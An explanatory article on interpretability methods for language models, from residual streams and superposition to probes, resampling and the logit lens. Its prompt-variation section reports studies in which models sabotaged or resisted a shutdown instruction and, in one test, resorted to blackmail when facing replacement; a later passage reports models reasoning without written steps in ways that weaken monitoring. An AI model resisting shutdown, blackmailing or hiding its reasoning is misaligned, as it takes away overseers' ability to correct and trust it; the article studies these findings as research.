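# Methods for inspecting a language model's internal representations when interpretability research is stuck

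## What is inside a language model and what being stuck means

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a probability for every possible next piece of text. Interpretability is the study of what such a network has learned and why it behaves as it does. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, studies the network's internals, which are its learned weights and the numbers it computes with them between input and output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that researchers can directly record and overwrite a network's internal states, a kind of access nobody has to a brain. But the numbers aren't labeled, so most of the work consists of guessing what some of them represent and testing the guess, and quite often a researcher has no guess to test.

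### From text to a prediction

A small separate program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens. A common word is usually one token and a rarer word is usually several, so "photoperiodism" may become "photo" followed by other fragments. The model then looks up a vector for each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that researchers often study, each vector has 4,096 numbers. Each vector passes through a stack of layers (32 in that model), and each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and every token position has one.

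A layer adds to the residual stream twice, first through an attention block and then through a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. If hₖ stands for the residual stream after layer k, and h′ₖ for its value halfway through that layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step:

h′ₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attentionₖ(hₖ₋₁)

hₖ = h′ₖ + MLPₖ(h′ₖ)

The attention block moves information between positions. It has several heads working in parallel, and each head computes three shorter vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, then turns the match scores into weights that sum to one. It uses these weights to mix the values, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the residual stream at the current position. The MLP block handles each position on its own. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to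 get a longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the longer vector are the MLP's neurons. Barez and colleagues describe attention as mainly routing and combining information across positions, and MLPs as often transforming it and retrieving facts, though this division is rough.

Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. A researcher can therefore isolate one block's contribution or examine the sum partway through the model.

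The unembedding matrix comes after the last layer and has one row for every token in the vocabulary. A token's score, called its logit, is the dot product of its row with the final vector at the last position. For the text "He is the", the token "king" might have a fairly high logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of all of them. The whole computation, from input tokens to prediction, is one forward pass. To write a longer text, the model runs one forward pass per token and adds each chosen token to the input for the next pass. Models generate a chain of thought, the reasoning text that many of them write before an answer, in the same way.

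An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at a given layer and token position. Almost every method for looking inside a model starts from activations.

### Concepts as directions

In 2013 researchers noticed a regularity in the word vectors of an earlier kind of language model. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman". One and the same vector v therefore carries a male word to its female counterpart:

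queen ≈ king + v

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, follow the idea from there to its modern form, which Elhage and colleagues popularised in 2022: neural networks represent features as directions in activation space. A feature here is a property of the input, or of the model's own computation, that the model represents internally. A direction is a vector in the space of possible activations. If a direction φ stands for a concept, two things should follow. The dot product φ · h should measure how strongly the concept is present in an activation h, and adding a multiple of φ to h should push the model's behaviour towards the concept. Under the strong version of the hypothesis this holds for all features, and an activation is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions:

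h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

The weak version says only that some features work this way.

Plenty of evidence supports the weak version, but it comes one feature at a time. For example, Nanda and colleagues studied OthelloGPT, a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. They tried to read the state of the board from its activations with linear probes, small classifiers that predict a labelled property from a weighted sum of an activation's values. The probes reached 62–75% accuracy when the labels were "black" and "white", but 99% at the fourth of the model's seven layers when the labels were "mine" and "yours". The model did represent the board as a set of directions, but in different terms from those a human would try first. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation has a definite meaning only for a specified model, location in the model,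 feature definition and dataset. They also note that the best-known theoretical results cover only the last layer, while much interpretability work assumes linearity in the middle layers.

Known exceptions include the days of the week, which lie on a circle in GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B, and numbers in two-digit addition, which lie on a spiral. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) also found that colours lie on a curved surface along which the model's outputs change smoothly. In July 2024, Anthropic's interpretability researchers argued on the Transformer Circuits Thread that features with several dimensions would require little change to most work, provided that representations are still linear in the sense that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. They wrote that if this condition failed, the work would have to start over.

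### More features than dimensions

It would be simpler to skip directions and read the neurons one at a time. Early researchers tried, and kept finding neurons with apparently unrelated triggers. The most famous one, in an image model, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation has been superposition, the packing of more features into a space than it has dimensions. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at exact right angles, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. The price is interference. If all the directions have length one, measuring the first feature in the sum above gives

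φ₁ · h ≈ α₁ + α₂(φ₁ · φ₂) + α₃(φ₁ · φ₃) + …

Every term after α₁ is noise from other features. The noise can stay tolerable because each overlap φ₁ · φⱼ is small and most of the α's are zero on any one text. But it does not vanish, and the direction a researcher finds for one concept will usually overlap a little with the directions for many others.

Neurons with several triggers do not prove superposition. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways they could arise. In the simplest, a model has no more features than dimensions, but their directions don't line up with individual neurons. In 2026 several researchers also reopened the question of how mixed neurons are. That October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, Cammarata included, had misread its founding examples. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B,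 Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, using weaker tools on an older model, had estimated that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable. Cammarata says the new figure depends on the threshold for what counts as one job.

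Other work supports this. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the output. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the learned dictionaries that researchers had built to replace them.

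These results are about MLP neurons, and the residual stream may well be different. An MLP's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special status. Nothing singles out the residual stream's 4,096 coordinates in that way, so a concept there can lie along any direction. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but none in the neurons. Most of the quick methods for inspecting a model work on the residual stream, where a researcher has to look for directions whichever side is right about neurons.

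### Being stuck

In April 2025, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, divided the research process into four stages. In ideation, the researcher chooses a problem. In exploration, the researcher aims only to gain information, and can start from a question as loose as "what changes in a model during chat training?" Understanding begins once the researcher has a hypothesis definite enough to test, such as that chat models store a summary of the user's prompt at the marker that ends the user's turn. In distillation, the researcher reduces the result to a few claims, with enough evidence to convince a sceptic.

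Nanda thinks that junior researchers often get stuck because they have mistaken their stage. They believe they ought to have a hypothesis and an obvious next experiment, and feel bad for having neither, when in fact they are still exploring and nobody at that point would have them. By Nanda's account, working out what is going on often takes up more than half of a project. The remedy is a set of standard moves to "gain surface area", that is, to turn up raw material from which ideas might come:

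- Read the model's outputs and its chain of thought.
- Change the prompt.
- Read examples from the dataset.
- Probe for a concept.
- Look at a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, or at an attribution graph, a diagram of how the entries in such a dictionary contribute to one another and to the output on one prompt.
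- Try the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate layer and so reads it as a ranked list of tokens.
- Try steering, which means adding a direction to the activations during a forward pass and watching what happens to the behaviour.

This is advice from one experienced researcher, Nanda, who drew it from supervising projects and says it isn't the definitive way to do research. It includes time limits for approaches from which the researcher learns nothing. The list predates the Jacobian lens of 2026, which reads an intermediate layer by its average causal effect on present and later outputs. It also leaves out activation readers, which are language models that describe another model's activations in sentences. Nanda warns that a researcher faced with something mysterious should put most of the probability on "something I haven't thought of yet". This is an argument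 for trying several methods that take little effort, because a method that can only confirm or reject the researcher's current idea is then of limited help.

### Present, used, computed

Exploration eventually leads to claims about the model, and different kinds of claims need different evidence. Lenses, activation readers, probes and sparse autoencoders can support a claim that some information is present in an activation. Steering, ablation (removing a component or direction) and activation patching (copying an activation from one run into another) can support a claim that the model uses the information. Attribution graphs can support a claim that a particular mechanism computes it, once interventions have confirmed the links they show.

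*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of a model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe on some layer predicts refusals accurately, the researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusals. If overwriting the layer's activations makes the model refuse, the researcher can say that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. This doesn't establish whether the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or whether the intervention would still work against new kinds of jailbreak (prompts that get around a model's refusals).

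Probes can find information that a model doesn't use and miss information that it does. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers, image models with the same kind of architecture as language models, on a counting task. In the final layer, probes on the tokens covering the objects recovered the count with high accuracy, but patching those tokens no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens flipped the answer even though probes found little information about the count in them, so a researcher with only the probe results would have picked the wrong layer.

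Claims about mechanism require the most evidence. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe three steps: decompose the network into parts, describe what each part does, and validate the descriptions. Researchers disagree even about how to choose the parts. Sharkey and colleagues argued that single neurons and attention heads are not the natural units, but the 2026 results have cast doubt on this for neurons.

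## Reading outputs, varying prompts and reading dataset examples

The first three methods on Nanda's list use only text: the model's outputs, the prompts, and the examples the researcher has been using. They take minutes or hours, and the first two work even when the researcher cannot download the model's weights. They can also remove the need to study the model's internals, because a behaviour that seems to need an internal explanation may come from an ambiguous instruction or an unintended difference between two sets of prompts.

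### Reading many outputs and changing the prompt

A model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so one output is one draw. A startling transcript might turn up in half of all runs or in one run out of a thousand, and the two cases probably have different explanations. The researcher therefore runs the same prompt many times and counts. If a behaviour has a true rate p, the rate observed over n runs has a standard error of

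√(p(1 − p)/n)

which is five percentage points when p is 0.5 and n is 100. If the behaviour never appears in n runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

After counting how often a behaviour appears, the researcher reads the outputs for ideas about its cause, looking at what the model wrote just before the behaviour and at what the runs without it have in common. The researcher then changes one element of the prompt, runs it the same number of times, and compares the counts. It helps to include a few changes that shouldn't matter, such as a paraphrase or a different name, to see how much the rate varies anyway.

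A 2025 dispute about shutdown shows how much researchers can learn this way. Palisade Research, an AI research group, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine. OpenAI's model o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. One possible explanation was that the model valued its own survival.

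Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar test that July, mainly for the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team began by reading the model's reasoning when the shutdown notice arrived. When the model failed to comply, it wrote that it had to finish its main task, or at least not lose its progress. It also often wrote that the notice might be part of the puzzle. The team then varied the set-up and ran each version 1,000 times.

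| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
| --- | --- |
| Shutdown notice arrives mid-task, with no advance warning | 7% |
| Instructions warn that a notice may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
| Instructions make clear that allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| As above, and the model learns that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
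| Original instructions, but the notice arrives after the task is finished | 100% |

If the model had been protecting itself, the threat to wipe it should have lowered compliance, and finishing the maths shouldn't have raised it. A model trying to complete its task would behave as the table shows. The team concluded that unclear instructions about conflicting goals had caused the resistance in this environment. It also tested the clarified instructions on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which didn't require access to the models' activations. Neither model tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

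The 7% comes from a strict count that treated any action other than immediate compliance as a failure, even looking at the files, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage. Two things changed between the 84% and 100% results. The team had noticed that Gemini sometimes did nothing, apparently because it interpreted doing nothing as the way to accept a shutdown, so the new instructions also told it to keep issuing the command. The last row of the table is cleaner evidence because the instructions didn't change there.

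Palisade had meanwhile tried its own clarified prompts and found that some resistance remained. When the DeepMind team ran those prompts in its own environment, they worked less well there too. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Palisade's paper, covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. It reports that behaviour depended on the instruction's strength, clarity and position. The researchers were surprised that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

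Both groups came to agree that something like a drive to complete tasks explains much of the behaviour, but they could still disagree about how reassuring that is. Critics of the DeepMind analysis replied that almost any goal is easier to reach if the system pursuing it keeps running, so a model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths already shows the pattern that worries safety researchers. The response was that a prompt can overrule a goal that came from the prompt, but not one that a model carries from one context to the next. The result also covers only one environment. In a different test, Anthropic found that most models still resorted to blackmail when faced with replacement, even with no assigned goal.

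### Resampling from a sentence of the reasoning

Changing the prompt tests the effect of text that comes before the model starts writing. A researcher may instead want to know which part of a long chain of thought mattered. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) has the model write the continuation again. Deleting a sentence by hand is a poor test because the text after it was written with that sentence in place.

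Their method goes through a chain of thought one sentence at a time. For a sentence Sᵢ, they keep everything before it and let the model continue to a final answer 100 times, writing a new sentence Tᵢ in that place. They do the same with Sᵢ kept. This gives two distributions over final answers, and they measure how far apart the two are:

importance(Sᵢ) = D( answers when Tᵢ replaces Sᵢ ‖ answers when Sᵢ stays )

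Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For distributions p and q, it is the sum over answers a of p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)), which is zero when the two match. The model often writes a Tᵢ that nearly repeats Sᵢ, and such runs reveal little about what happens without Sᵢ. Bogdan and colleagues therefore keep only the runs in which Tᵢ differs in meaning from Sᵢ. They judge this by comparing numerical representations of the two sentences from a separate model.

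One of their problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five base-16 digits by four bits each to get 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The share of correct answers falls steadily in runs restarted from sentences 6 to 12, then jumps at sentence 13, where the model switches to converting the number to decimal. The model then computes 419,430, finds that this needs 19 bits, identifies the conflict with its earlier answer, and eventually works out where the 20 came from.

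An older way to measure a sentence's importance is to interrupt the model after it and force an immediate answer. Here that misses sentence 13, because the model has chosen a method but hasn't yet done the calculation. Forced answers also made the sentences that carry out calculations look most important across the study's 20 chains of thought, which came from one 14-billion-parameter model working on ten hard maths problems. When measured by resampling, the most important sentences were those that make a plan or express doubt and turn back. The calculations mostly follow once the model has a plan.

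The chains of thought in the study averaged 144 sentences, so testing every sentence of one chain takes about 14,000 continuations. A stuck researcher can run far fewer, for example by resampling only before and after the two or three sentences that look like turning points.

A sentence can score low and still have affected the answer. The model may have several routes to the same answer, in which case removing the one it used changes little. The content of a removed sentence can also reappear a few lines later, so *Thought Branches* (2025) resamples repeatedly to measure how resilient a sentence is. Bogdan and colleagues compared their scores for how much one sentence affects another with scores from an internal method, in which they blocked all attention to a sentence and measured how much the predictions for later tokens changed. The two sets of scores agreed modestly, with an average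 rank correlation of 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They regard this as substantial, given that resampling is noisy and also picks up indirect effects. Blocking attention also puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

All of this applies to reasoning that the model writes down, and models can do more and more reasoning without writing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written steps, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* follows an earlier forecast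 by the same researchers, based on data up to April 2026, that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028. The trend will probably continue, since Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that reasoning without a chain of thought improves as models get better at predicting text. If a consideration is missing from a recent model's written reasoning, that is only weak evidence that it played no part.

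### Reading the examples behind a probe or a contrast

Many methods in later sections start with two sets of texts, one with some property and one without. The researcher trains a probe to tell the two sets' activations apart, or subtracts one set's average activation from the other's to get a direction. Either way, the result reflects every systematic difference between the sets, including those the researcher hasn't noticed.

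Suppose a researcher wants to find a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and collects 200 harmful requests from a safety benchmark and 200 harmless ones from a log of ordinary chats. The benchmark requests are mostly commands that end in a full stop, and the chat messages are mostly questions. A probe trained on the last token's activation can score close to 100% by telling a full stop from a question mark. It would appear to detect harm, but it would misclassify harmful questions.

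Half an hour of reading usually exposes a confound this crude. The researcher can shuffle the two sets together, hide the labels, and try to sort the texts on anything except the property of interest. After training, it also helps to read the texts on which the probe is most confident and those it gets wrong. The researcher can automate part of the check by training a second classifier on length, punctuation and word counts alone. If it does about as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy on this dataset is not evidence that it found anything beyond these surface features. The researcher can fix the dataset by writing pairs that differ in little besides the property of interest, such as a question about picking the lock on one's own front door and the same question about a neighbour's.

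### Reading the texts that most activate a neuron

A researcher who starts from a neuron, or from a latent (one entry in a sparse autoencoder's learned dictionary), wants to know what it responds to. They usually run a large collection of texts through the model, sort the texts by how strongly the neuron or latent responds, and read the top ten or twenty. These often have an obvious theme.

Reading the sentences that most activate a neuron can be badly misleading, as *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) showed. The researchers picked neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and read the sentences from one dataset that activated it most. These strongly suggested that the neuron encoded something about song titles, or perhaps the grammar that the sentences shared. When the researchers repeated this with other datasets,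 the top sentences from each had a clear theme, but the themes were unrelated. They found that this happened generally in BERT, and they recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

Interference between overlapping directions is one possible explanation for why a unit's top examples show different concepts on different datasets. A unit that overlaps somewhat with many concepts will respond most to whichever of them is well represented in the dataset. The same unit's top examples would be song titles on a dataset full of them, and something else on a dataset that has none.

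Sampling from several datasets tests for this directly. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used a version of this test on neurons that promote one particular next token. Its prompts came from the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and each neuron's strongest examples came from at least two of them. Two is a low threshold, and the researchers acknowledge that the illusion could still occur for a neuron whose strongest responses are all to one kind of text. As further evidence, they found that removing an attention head linked to a neuron lowered the probability of the expected token more on prompts where that head was active than on other prompts.

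The top examples can also make a latent look more specific than it is. Suppose a latent is active on 20,000 tokens in a large sample. The top 20 are a thousandth of those cases, and they may all mention one famous bridge, while the middle of the range covers bridges in general and the bottom covers any large structure. Someone who reads only the top 20 will call it a latent for the famous bridge, and will then misread it on the next prompt, where it will most likely be only weakly active.

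To avoid this, the researcher divides the range from zero to the maximum into, say, ten bands and reads ten texts from each. For MLP neurons, the same is worth doing below zero, since Cammarata's audits treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as having separate functions. The lower bands usually hold most of the cases, so they should carry more weight in a description of the unit's typical behaviour. The researcher should also look for texts that contain the supposed concept and check whether the unit responds to them, because reading only texts on which it is active cannot reveal the ones it missed. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes a more formal version from 2020, in which Suau and colleagues treated a neuron's activation as a score for a concept and measured how accurately it predicted whether the concept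 was present.

A label that holds up across datasets and bands is much safer than one from a top-ten list, but it still depends on which texts somebody chose to include. It is hard to say how common the illusion is in current models. The 2026 audits found most MLP neurons far more consistent than the BERT result suggests, but BERT is a different and much older model.

### Labels written by a language model

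A sparse autoencoder can have far more latents than people could label by hand, so researchers use a language model to label them. In an early example from 2023, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write explanations of neurons from records of their activity. In the simplest setup, researchers give the model several texts with the activation marked on each token, and it writes a short phrase describing what the texts have in common.

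The labelling model has only those texts to work from. If they are all top examples from one dataset, it will describe the same song titles that fooled human readers, and a short label is easier to trust than the examples behind it. Researchers can test a label by giving it to another model, without the examples, and asking it to predict where the unit will be active in new texts. The more accurate the predictions, the better the label. This test catches vague or wrong labels, but it misses the BERT illusion if the new texts come from the same dataset as the old ones, because a label that is right only on that dataset will still predict well there.

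Automatic labeling saves people from reading the examples, but it doesn't solve the sampling problem. An automatic label can be about as trustworthy as a careful person's if both the examples used to write it and the texts used to test it come from several datasets and the whole range of activation. Labels are often published without an explanation of how the texts were chosen. When a conclusion rests on a handful of latents, it is sensible to read the examples for each one.

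### Looking for the cause in the training data

A model's training data sometimes explains its behaviour. A model that picked up an odd habit during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) may have seen the habit in some of the examples. A researcher who has the data can quickly search it for phrases typical of the habit and read a hundred random examples, but developers often don't release the data even when they release the weights.

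When a dataset is too large to read in full, researchers can turn each text into a vector, group similar vectors into clusters, and read a few texts from each. But ordinary text vectors don't show why two texts were grouped together. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) replaces them with a record of which sparse autoencoder latents are active in each text. Each entry in the record has a label, and researchers can compare two collections by finding which latents are more common in one of them.

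The same approach works on a model's outputs. *Interpretable Embeddings* reports, among other differences, that xAI's Grok-4 was more likely than a Qwen3 model to anticipate what the user might need or offer to refine its answer, and more likely to discuss its own reasoning or persona. The toolkit's comparison of answers to a "deployment" prompt and an "evaluation" prompt is less clear, because the first group supposedly has more step-by-step reasoning and the second supposedly has detailed step-by-step walkthroughs. A researcher would have to read the answers to know whether those descriptions differ meaningfully. The labels on the latents usually come from the automatic process described above, so any of them may be wrong for a given collection.

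A researcher who already suspects a particular trait can run a narrower search. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in the residual stream that represent character traits. Researchers can extract one automatically from a plain-language description of the trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists data screening among their uses. In outline, the researcher runs each training example through the model, takes the dot product of its activations with the vector, and reads the highest-scoring examples first. This can find texts that a keyword search would miss because their wording doesn't name the trait. Some texts may score highly for other reasons, since the vector will overlap with directions for other concepts.

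A suspicious cluster of training examples may not be the cause of a behaviour. Other parts of the data may teach the same behaviour, or it may come from an earlier stage of training. The direct test is to remove the examples, train again, and see whether the behaviour goes away. This may take an afternoon for a small fine-tuning run, but hardly anyone can afford to repeat the main training run of a large model.

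## The logit lens: decoding intermediate layers into words

Given the text "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model should put "Austin" near the top of its predictions, but the output doesn't show whether it identified Texas on the way. The logit lens is the easiest way to look for that intermediate step. It applies the unembedding matrix, which the model itself uses only at the end, to residual-stream vectors from the middle of the network. The researcher needs access to the activations but doesn't have to train anything, and one forward pass provides readings at every layer and token position.

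### From a vector to a ranked list

If hₖ is the residual stream after layer k and W_U is the unembedding matrix, the lens computes

softmax(W_U norm(hₖ))

Here norm is the model's final normalisation, the rescaling step missing from the earlier formulas. In most recent models it divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned constant, so a short vector from an early layer has roughly the usual scale when it reaches the unembedding matrix. The researcher then applies the matrix and softmax, sorts the vocabulary by probability and reads the top ten or so tokens. Applied after the last layer, the formula gives the model's real output, so a mismatch there means a bug. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) ran this check on every prompt.

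A toy example with two dimensions, three tokens and no normalisation shows the arithmetic. The rows of W_U are (1, 0) for "Texas", (0, 1) for "Austin" and (−1, −1) for "the". The residual stream is (2, 0.5) at a middle layer and (0.5, 2) at a later one.

| State | Logits: Texas, Austin, the | Probabilities: Texas, Austin, the |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 0.5) | 2, 0.5, −2.5 | 81%, 18%, 1% |
| (0.5, 2) | 0.5, 2, −2.5 | 18%, 81%, 1% |

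A model that identifies the state first and then recalls its capital could produce this pattern, though so could other computations.

### Why it can work, and when it can't

The final state is the middle state plus the updates from all the later layers:

final state = hₖ + uₖ₊₁ + uₖ₊₂ + … + (the last layer's update)

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the logit lens as setting the updates from all later layers to zero, so a reading shows what the model would output if those layers did nothing.

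The logit lens is only informative if the middle layer uses the same coordinates as the last one, which isn't guaranteed. A model could perform the same computation but rotate the vector at every layer, and the lens would return nonsense. The lens often works on real models because a direction written by one layer stays in the residual stream unless a later layer changes it. But a middle layer can represent Texas along a direction other than the "Texas" row of W_U. If the toy model stored Texas as (−2, −2) and later layers converted it, the lens would assign "the" more than 99% probability at the middle layer.

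### The tuned lens

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 on GPT-2, where its predictions converge fairly steadily on the model's final output. The method did badly on several other models. It gave little of use on GPT-Neo, and Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token was often the input token. The lens was also biased towards some tokens regardless of the text. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average probabilities differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits, compared with a gap of 0.0068 bits between the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model.

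Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer:

softmax(W_U norm(Aₖhₖ + bₖ))

The constant vector bₖ approximates the average of the missing updates, and the matrix Aₖ converts the layer's coordinates into the last layer's. The researcher freezes the model, runs ordinary text through it, and adjusts Aₖ and bₖ to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's. Training the lens this way largely removed the bias, and its readings predicted the model's output much better than the plain lens's did.

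But predicting the output is the wrong goal for someone looking for intermediate steps. In the toy example, a translator that swaps the two coordinates turns (2, 0.5) into (0.5, 2). This matches the final answer perfectly, but "Texas" no longer ranks first at the only layer where it did before. A real translator can't be this specific because it uses one matrix for all texts, but training still pushes it toward the final answer.

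*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) shows this happening in one of Anthropic's models. On a question with the answer "red" and the intermediate step "Mars", the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward and ranked "Mars" low, if at all. The plain lens gave "Mars" and then "red", but only fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58. Gurnee and colleagues say they have learned nothing useful from the tuned lens beyond what they get from the plain lens and their own Jacobian lens, which corrects for the change of coordinates in a different way. They call the plain lens "a very useful tool" in practice.

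The tuned lens has a further problem in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that Aₖ does almost nothing there, and that the advantage over the plain lens comes from bₖ, which is the same for every text. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) had used the tuned lens to argue that models start from statistical guesses. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, over 75% of the top tokens were among the ten most frequent in the language, compared with about a third of the final predictions. But a constant trained to predict the output without using the input would also favour frequent tokens. Gupta and colleagues ran ablations on the lens and maintain that the pattern reflects the model, but some of it may well come from the lens.

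### Direct logit attribution

The same projection works on a single contribution to the residual stream. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) writes out the sum. If w is the unembedding row for some token, aₖ is what layer k's attention block added at the last position, and mₖ is what its MLP block added, then, ignoring normalisation,

logit = w · h₀ + (w · a₁ + w · a₂ + …) + (w · m₁ + w · m₂ + …)

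Each term is one block's direct effect on the token's score, and the attention terms can be split further into one term per head. This decomposition is called direct logit attribution. In the toy example, the computation between the two states added (−1.5, 1.5), which lowered the logit for "Texas" by 1.5, raised the logit for "Austin" by 1.5 and did not change the logit for "the". When the final vector is normalised, researchers usually apply its rescaling factor to every term so that the terms still add up to the token's score.

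*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) used the method on a model that fills digits into a Sudoku-style grid. One head attended to a group of columns. If a digit was already present in one of those columns, the head lowered that digit's logit for every cell in the column and slightly raised it in the group's other columns. The attribution suggested that the head rules out illegal moves, and the researchers tested such heads by ablation.

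Direct attribution misses the effects a head has through the layers above it. According to *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), later attention heads may amplify or cancel a head's output. Later MLPs may also turn that output into something that favours the answer only after their nonlinear step, which no linear readout can recover. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, some late heads in a Gemma model had a direct attribution of zero, yet ablating them changed how strongly the model favoured the wrong sign on one type of problem.

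A large attribution can also mislead. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) found a first-layer head in a four-layer model whose output was about 91% erased by six later heads. Direct attribution would suggest that the early head promoted certain tokens and the later heads suppressed them, when the later heads were mainly removing the early head's output. Most of the erasure disappeared when the later heads were prevented from reading that output.

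### Using the readings

The lens is often most useful for narrowing a search to a few layers. *Semantic Gravity Wells* studied prompts that tell a model not to use a particular word, and tracked the word's probability through 28 layers. The probability stayed near zero up to layer 21. It then kept rising in runs where the model went on to use the word, but peaked around layer 25 and fell in runs where the model obeyed. Without the instruction, the probability looked the same for both groups of prompts. A stuck researcher could therefore start patching in the last six layers, though the instruction could have had an effect earlier in a form the lens can't decode.

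*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) also applies the lens to pairs of prompts, ones that mean the same but get different answers, and records the first layer at which the top tokens differ. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compares words such as "bank" in two contexts, in three models of up to 32 billion parameters. The activations for the two meanings were furthest apart in the middle layers and then became more alike, while the lens's predictions differed most in the final layers. Patching confirmed that the late activations still determined the output. Someone who measured only how similar the activations were might have concluded that the distinction was fading.

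Readings from early and middle layers are much weaker evidence. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) uses only the last ten layers for this reason. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) asked models to choose between two answer letters, and in the middle layers the top token was often an ordinary word rather than either letter. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) tested eight models that handle sound and video as well as text. In three of them, the lens gave almost no signal at any layer, while trained probes recovered the relevant information with 83–99% accuracy.

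So a token's absence from the lens's output is weak evidence that the activation doesn't encode it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared the lens with Patchscopes, a method that prompts a model to describe an activation, on 8,864 reasoning steps. At middle depth, the two agreed on 75.6% of steps about whether the activation already pointed to the answer. In essentially all the other cases, Patchscopes found the answer and the lens didn't. These results count against the paper's conclusion that any mismatch the lens finds between reasoning and answer is independently confirmed, since those are the cases in which Patchscopes disagreed. However, Patchscopes can guess from context, so some of its extra answers may be wrong.

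Concepts that take several tokens cause a different problem, because W_U has no row for them. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, gave Llama-3.1-8B a description that leads through "black hole" to "event horizon". The Jacobian lens, which shares this limit, ranked "black" eighth, but "black" would fit "black coffee" just as well. Their models completed the concept in 89.9% of cases when given the prompt and the right first token. A researcher can therefore ask the model to continue from a suspicious fragment and treat the result as a guess to test.

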